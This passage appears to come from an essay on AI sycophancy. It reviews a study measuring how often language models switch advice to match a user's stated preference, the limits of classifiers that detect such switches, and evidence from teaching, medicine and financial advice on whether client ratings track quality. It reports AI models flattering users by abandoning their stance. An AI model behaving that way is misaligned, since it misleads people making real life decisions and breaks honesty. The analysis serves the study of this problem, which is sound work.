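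4. They labelled an answer sycophantic if it switched to the user's side and non-sycophantic if it held to the original stance.

This produced 290,460 labelled answers. The share that switched ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral 7B, a much smaller and older model. More capable models switched less. Answers switched 39% of the time on education, about 32% on relationships and on the workplace, 13% on health and 7% on the environment.

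The label measures inconsistency and does not account for outcomes. Nobody followed the advice, and the researchers deliberately chose topics with no correct answer, so they could not have determined whether a switch left anyone worse off. The word "harmful" in the title is based on other studies of how sycophancy affects people. An advantage of measuring inconsistency is that users' approval cannot influence the label.

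A measure of inconsistency can flag harmless answers and miss harmful ones. Jiang and colleagues argue that a switch can only reflect sycophancy, because the user has supplied no relevant information. That is doubtful for personal choices, since whether evening classes are a good idea depends partly on whether the person wants to take them. Switching was more common on such topics, and the researchers suspect that models give way when a user seems entitled to a preference. Some of those switches may have been good advice.

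The method also misses harmful endorsements that are consistent with the model's neutral answer. Suppose a model, when asked neutrally, answers that leaving a salaried job to start a business is good. It will also tell the bookkeeper to go ahead, and that response will be labeled non-sycophantic because the answer has not changed. The label does not take into account her eight months of savings or her lack of customers. If the model had answered neutrally that such a move is bad, then endorsed it after she said she would like to try, the response would be labeled sycophantic.

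Jiang and colleagues then trained classifiers to recognise whether a model had switched its view, using only its answer and not the question or its original view. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random sycophantic answer above a random non-sycophantic one. Guessing scores 50%. The best classifier averaged 70.1% when trained and tested on the same family of models. General-purpose language models given the task without training for it did little better than guessing, at 53.6% and 59.0%.

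Classifiers often had the most trouble detecting switches by the models that switched least. On answers from GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, every classifier was close to guessing. Classifiers also did worse on unfamiliar models, averaging 66.7% within a family and 59.5% on other families in one test. Training on all nine open models and testing on OpenAI's raised the score to about 79%, but the researchers call their own contribution to this increase small. The task may be harder than real use in one respect, because the researchers told the models not to mention the user's preference at the start of an answer, and ordinary answers often do.

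With scores like these, most warnings would be false alarms. OpenAI's models switched in about 12% of answers. Suppose a classifier catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 40% of the rest, which is roughly how the better classifiers did on these models. Of every 1,000 answers, it would flag 72 of the 120 that switched and 352 of the 880 that did not, so about one warning in six would be right. Users who saw these warnings would soon learn to ignore them.

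A company can test directly whether a user's stated preference changed the model's advice, which is easier than guessing from the text. It can remove the preference from the question, ask the model again several times, and compare the answers. It could do this for a sample of users who asked about resigning or moving house, then contact them a year later to ask what they did and how it went. Sharma and colleagues recommend a step in this direction. They propose that assistants check in with users periodically and that training take account of long-term outcomes. The company would also have to choose at random which users got the answer that ignored their preference, because users whose preference changes the model's answer may have weaker plans than the others.

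## Teaching, medicine and finance: ratings compared with later results

It is still rare to ask users a year after they get AI advice how their decisions went. Some older professions have better data, because they have records of both what clients thought of the service and what happened to them afterwards. University teaching is the clearest case, where students rate a professor at the end of a course and then take harder courses that build on it.

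### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used the records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The registrar assigned students to professors at random, so popular professors did not end up with better students. Everyone teaching introductory calculus followed the same syllabus and gave the same exam. The professors also divided the marking by question, so none of them could please a class with generous grades. Every student, including humanities majors, then had to take further mathematics, physics and engineering courses that required calculus. The effects of good or bad teaching therefore showed up for everyone, whereas the results of a user's plan never appear if the user drops it.

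Carrell and West estimated how well each calculus professor's students did in the calculus course and in later courses. On both measures, a professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' marks by about 0.05 standard deviations. But the professors with the best calculus results tended to have worse results later. Professors with more than three years' teaching experience were about 0.8 standard deviations below their colleagues on the calculus measure and about 0.7 above them on the later one.

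Carrell and West ranked professors by how effectively students said the professors had helped them learn. This ranking had a correlation of 0.36 with students' calculus results but −0.31 with their results in later courses. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in the ratings. Higher answers to a survey question about how much students had learned were also associated with worse later results.

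This is an inverted signal, and the random assignment makes it more convincing than the thumbs ratings from Claude users. It is still weaker than it first looks, for several reasons:

- All six survey questions that Carrell and West report had a negative relationship with later results, but only three of the six were significant at the 5% level.
- The estimated covariance between a professor's effects on calculus marks and on later marks was negative but not statistically significant.
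- The article covers only calculus, where the marking was most uniform. In the abstract of their 2008 working paper, Carrell and West write that ratings across all subjects were "poor predictors" of later achievement, which suggests a blind signal rather than an inverted one.
- Students who got a low calculus mark may have worked harder afterwards to make up for it, which would make an unpopular professor look better than he was.

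The harm to each student was also small. One extra point in a professor's rating for how much students had learned was associated with later marks only about 0.02 standard deviations lower. The ratings would still mislead a dean who used them to choose whom to promote.

### Demanding teachers at Bocconi

In *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found the same negative relationship at Bocconi University in Milan, whose graduates go into ordinary jobs. In their 2011 working paper, they followed students who enrolled in 1998 and whom the university randomly assigned to a class for each compulsory course. The researchers measured a teacher's effectiveness by the grades students earned in their other compulsory courses from that term onwards, adjusting for class size, the mix of students and the teacher's own characteristics. On average, the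 gap between the best and worst teachers of a course was 0.23 standard deviations in those grades, which the researchers equate to about 1.4% of a graduate's starting salary.

A teacher who was one standard deviation more effective received overall ratings about half a standard deviation lower, which would move a teacher from the middle of the ranking to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students did well in the course's own exam received ratings about a quarter of a standard deviation higher.

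Students filled in the questionnaire during a lecture near the end of term, before the exam, so the ratings reflected immediate satisfaction and teachers could not have raised them with generous marks. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days. To check whether students had worked harder after a bad teacher, Braga and colleagues controlled for their earlier grades. The estimates of effectiveness changed little, which makes extra effort a less likely explanation at Bocconi, and perhaps at the Academy too.

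Braga and colleagues explain the ratings by the effort that good teaching demands. In their model, a student's grade x depends on how much of the course is real teaching (μ) and how much is preparation for the test (1 − μ):

x = μ × h(e) + (1 − μ) × x̄

Here e is the student's effort, h(e) is what that effort produces, and x̄ is the grade that test preparation gives everyone without effort. Students dislike effort, and more able students dislike it less. With ability η, a student's satisfaction is:

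U = x − e² / (2η)

Suppose, for simplicity, that h(e) = e and x̄ = 6. A student with ability η = 10 whose teacher only prepares the class for the test gets a 6 and does no work, so her satisfaction is 6. With a teacher who does only real teaching, her best choice is an effort of 10. She gets a 10, but the unpleasant work reduces her satisfaction to 5, so she gives the better teacher the lower rating. A student with η = 14 would get a 14 and have a satisfaction of 7 after subtracting 7 for the work, so she would rate the demanding teacher higher. In this example, everyone with an ability between 6 and 12 gets a better grade from the demanding teacher but prefers the one who teaches to the test.

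The model predicts that able students will rate teachers more accurately. Consistent with this, Braga and colleagues found that ratings were closer to the teacher's real effectiveness in classes with many high scorers on the admission test.

Good advice can also demand effort. If the assistant tells the bookkeeper to cater at weekends for three months before she resigns, she faces three months of extra work, whereas being told to go ahead requires no effort that evening. A user who has run a business before might find the trial period easier and value the advice more. Student ratings differ from ratings of the assistant, though, because students are rating a whole term of teaching and their professor isn't approving a plan they are attached to. The studies show that people can mark down a service for being demanding, but users might mark down a warning for other reasons too.

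### Pupils whose ratings predict learning

School research has been more favourable to ratings. *Learning about Teaching* (2010), an early report from the Gates Foundation's Measures of Effective Teaching project, compared American pupils' answers about their teachers with the pupils' progress on tests. Teachers whom one class rated highly tended to produce larger gains in their other classes too, particularly in mathematics. Using different classes matters because a class that is doing well might rate its teacher generously for that reason alone. The best predictors of gains were questions about whether the teacher kept order and gave challenging work.

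This contradicts the university studies less than it seems to. The pupils' ratings predicted progress on tests during the same period, and at the Academy and at Bocconi ratings also rose with students' results in the course they were rating. Ratings and results disagreed when Carrell and West and Braga and colleagues looked at later courses. The pupils also treated challenging lessons as a sign of good teaching, which casts doubt on the idea that people always give low ratings to teachers who make them work hard. The wording of the questions may have helped, since "Does this teacher make you think?" prompts pupils to describe what happens in the classroom, while "How good is this teacher?" invites them to report how they feel.

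### Satisfied patients and their later health

Doctors face the bookkeeper's problem in a more serious form, since a patient may ask for a treatment that will not help. In *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012), Fenton, Jerant and colleagues followed 51,946 American adults from a national survey. In the first year, patients rated their health care overall and answered questions about how well their doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and gave them time. The researchers divided the patients into four groups by satisfaction and looked at their health care in the following year. They also had death records for 36,428 of the patients, covering an average of 3.9 years.

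| Most satisfied quarter compared with the least satisfied | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of an emergency department visit | 8% lower | 16% lower to no difference |
| Odds of a hospital admission | 12% higher | 2% to 23% higher |
| Total spending on health care | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% higher |
| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher | 2.3% to 16.4% higher |
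| Risk of death | 26% higher | 5% to 53% higher |

Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors satisfy patients by granting their requests, and that the unnecessary tests and treatments that result do some harm. They cite research showing that doctors whose pay depends more on satisfaction are more likely to order advanced scans for sudden back pain, which rarely needs them. But they did not record what patients requested, so their own data do not show that granting requests caused the extra deaths.

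Serious illness does not seem to explain the higher risk of death among the most satisfied patients. Sicker patients see their doctors more, rely on them more and are more likely to die, but Fenton and colleagues adjusted for age, income, insurance, chronic diseases, earlier use of health care and patients' own reports of their health. The most satisfied patients also reported better physical and mental health than the least satisfied. When the researchers left out patients with poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases, the extra risk of death rose from 26% to 44%, whereas it should have shrunk if serious illness explained the result.

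These checks are useful but cannot rule out differences that the survey missed. For example, a patient with early cancer may report good health and be very grateful to the doctor who found it. According to MetaFilter's *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, which links to a response to the study by the physician Brenda Sirovich, the 26% excess in deaths is also far larger than the effects on more immediate measures, such as the 12% excess in admissions. If extra treatment caused the deaths, those extra admissions would have to be much more dangerous than ordinary ones. The study is good evidence that high satisfaction does not guarantee good care, but only weak evidence that satisfying patients raises their risk of death.

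A company interpreting thumbs ratings has the same difficulty. Users who approve of an answer may differ from those who don't in ways that affect how their decisions turn out, and the company knows much less about its users than Fenton and colleagues knew about their patients.

### With and without an antibiotic

Granting patients' requests for antibiotics comes closer to harmful endorsement. Most coughs and sore throats are viral, so antibiotics don't cure them but can cause side effects. Overuse also makes bacteria resistant, which harms other people. Many patients want a prescription anyway. *Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction in Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine* (Martinez, Rood and colleagues, 2018) covers about 8,400 online consultations for such infections, in which patients could rate the doctor from one to five stars.

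| What the patient received | Share giving five stars |
|---|---|
| An antibiotic | About 91% |
| Another prescription | 86% |
| No prescription | About 73% |

The patients weren't assigned at random. Some of those who received antibiotics must have needed them, and doctors who prescribe freely may be more agreeable in other ways. Even so, the table suggests how far approval might favour an adviser who always says yes. The threshold from the example of the two advisers is 1 − 73/91 here, or about a fifth. A doctor who gave everyone antibiotics would stay ahead in the ratings unless about that share of the satisfied patients who should not have had them later withdrew their approval.

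Probably few patients who take an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold would give a lower rating later. Colds clear up without treatment, so these patients get better and may credit the drug, while nobody can see the resistance it encouraged. Waiting a month to ask for the rating might even widen the gap between ratings and results.

The 18-point gap between an antibiotic and no prescription shrinks to 5 points when the doctor prescribes a different medicine, perhaps one that eases the symptoms. Fenton and colleagues also cite studies in which doctors turned down requests without lowering patients' satisfaction, by taking time to address their concerns. An assistant could do the same for the bookkeeper by giving her a plan for testing weekend demand as well as a warning. She might rate that answer nearly as highly as encouragement, but a company that compared only "go ahead" with a bare "don't"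 would not discover this.

### What patients can judge

Some reviews link higher patient ratings with better care. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety and effectiveness* (Doyle, Lennox and Bell, 2013) covered 55 studies and found that better experience generally went with better safety and effectiveness, across many diseases and kinds of care. The outcomes included health, use of preventive services and whether patients followed their treatment. Most of the studies were observational, so the healthier-patient objection applies to them, as the sicker-patient objection applies to Fenton and colleagues.

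Part of the conflict comes from what patients are rating. Patients are the best witnesses of whether a doctor listened, explained the tablets clearly or answered the bell at night, and these things can affect health directly. Fenton and colleagues mention that satisfied patients follow their doctors' recommendations more closely, so when the recommendation is sound, satisfaction helps to produce the result it predicts. The same link is a reason for caution about assistants, because a user who trusts a bad endorsement is also more likely to act on it.

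Patients are poor judges of whether a diagnosis was right or an operation necessary. Fenton later told Medscape that patients in most settings can't see the technical quality of their care, so it is only weakly related to their satisfaction, according to an interview summary in Mutu Pelayanan Kesehatan's *how to balance patient satisfaction and quality care*. His article cites a study of vulnerable older patients in which satisfaction was not associated with the technical quality of their care.

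Similarly, the bookkeeper can tell whether the assistant asked about her savings, explained its reasons and treated her with respect, but not whether its estimate of local demand was any good. Her ratings of those first three things might be worth using in training even if her overall thumbs-up is not, provided the company does not assume a courteous answer is correct.

### Financial advisers and their clients' mistakes

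Clients who seek financial advice are making decisions about their own lives, with money at stake and results that may be decades away. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) had trained actors visit financial advisers as clients with different investment portfolios and beliefs. *Middle Class Economics Forum*, a March 2015 statement by Schoar, describes more than 250 visits in the Boston area. Half of the actors were in their thirties and half in their early fifties, and all asked how to invest their retirement savings. Some wanted to buy whatever had recently risen, some held a lot of their employer's shares, and others already had a cheap, diversified set of index funds, which follow the whole market.

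Advisers generally failed to correct clients' mistakes, and they often reinforced mistaken beliefs when it suited their own interests. For example, they reinforced the belief in chasing past returns, which made expensive funds easier to sell. In about half of the visits, advisers strongly pushed actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments and charge more for it. They encouraged index funds in only 7.5% of visits. They told even clients with good, cheap portfolios to change them.

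This case differs from sycophancy, because an adviser who only wanted approval would have told that last group to keep what they had. These advisers agreed with clients when agreement led to a sale and disagreed when it did not, so their pay explains the advice better than their clients' wishes do. An AI company that earned money from users' purchases could face a similar temptation, on top of any pressure from ratings.

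The study also compares advice with a standard rather than with results. Finance research suggests that the average investor should choose low-fee index funds, so the researchers could call advice bad on the day it was given. A client would find it much harder to tell. Suppose she invests $100,000 for 30 years and the market returns 6% a year. She would end up with about $574,000 in an index fund with negligible fees, and about $432,000 in a fund that charges one percentage point more. The higher fee would cost her a quarter of what she could have had, but her money would still have more than quadrupled, so she may well be grateful to her adviser.

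Unlike the bookkeeper, an adviser's client can look up what she would have earned in an index fund, because those returns are public, though she may not do so. Germany required advisers to explain at the start of a session how they were paid, and Schoar reports that this had no noticeable effect, since an adviser can overwhelm a client with information. Users might just as easily ignore a notice that an assistant learns from their approval.

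Professional duties seem to have worked better. Advisers with a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the client's interest, gave better and less biased advice than those registered only as brokers. They were less likely to move clients out of index funds or to reinforce mistaken beliefs. This comparison is not randomised either, so more scrupulous people may have chosen the stricter role. Schoar argues for wider fiduciary standards that judge advice by whether it was sound when given, so that clients cannot sue merely because the market fell, and such a rule also avoids outcome bias.

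### When clients' ratings track quality

Most of the differences between these cases come from how much of a service's quality the client can see when rating it, and how much more effort, disappointment or delay the better service involves. If one unit of extra quality raises the rating by s because the client can see some of the benefit, and lowers it by c because better service is less pleasant, the rating changes by s − c. As quality improves, the rating rises when s is larger than c, stays the same when they are equal, and falls when c is larger.

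| Service | What the client can see when rating | Cost of better service to the client | Relationship between ratings and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing students for the course exam | Much of it | Low | Positive |
| Preparing students for later courses | Little | More study | Negative, or none |
| Listening and explaining by doctors | Nearly all of it | None | Mostly positive |
| Refusing an unneeded antibiotic | Almost nothing | Leaving without what they came for | Negative |

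This simplified account explains why the same students could judge one result well and another badly, and why groups differed. Able students at Bocconi found hard work less of a burden, so c was smaller for them and their ratings were more accurate. Patients who received another medicine were less disappointed, and the gap in star ratings almost disappeared.

A result that arrives sooner raises s, but only if the client sees it and connects it to the service. A student who struggles in aeronautics two years after an easy calculus course is unlikely to go back and lower her rating of the calculus professor, and the patient with a cold never learns that it would have cleared up anyway. For the invoice script, s is large and c is close to zero, so ratings should work well.

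The bookkeeper's question is most like the request for antibiotics. She wants a particular answer, she cannot judge whether it is sound, and the better answer may disappoint her. Her case is worse in that doctors have guidelines on when to prescribe, but there are none on when someone with eight months of savings should open a catering business. However, if the business fails, she will at least know that something went wrong, though she may blame the rent rather than the advice.

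Teaching is less like her case in content, but it is the better model for research. Carrell and West could test the ratings because the Academy assigned professors at random and required every student to take the later courses. In a randomised trial of an assistant, the equivalent of those required courses would be a follow-up that reached nearly everyone, including the people who stayed in their jobs.
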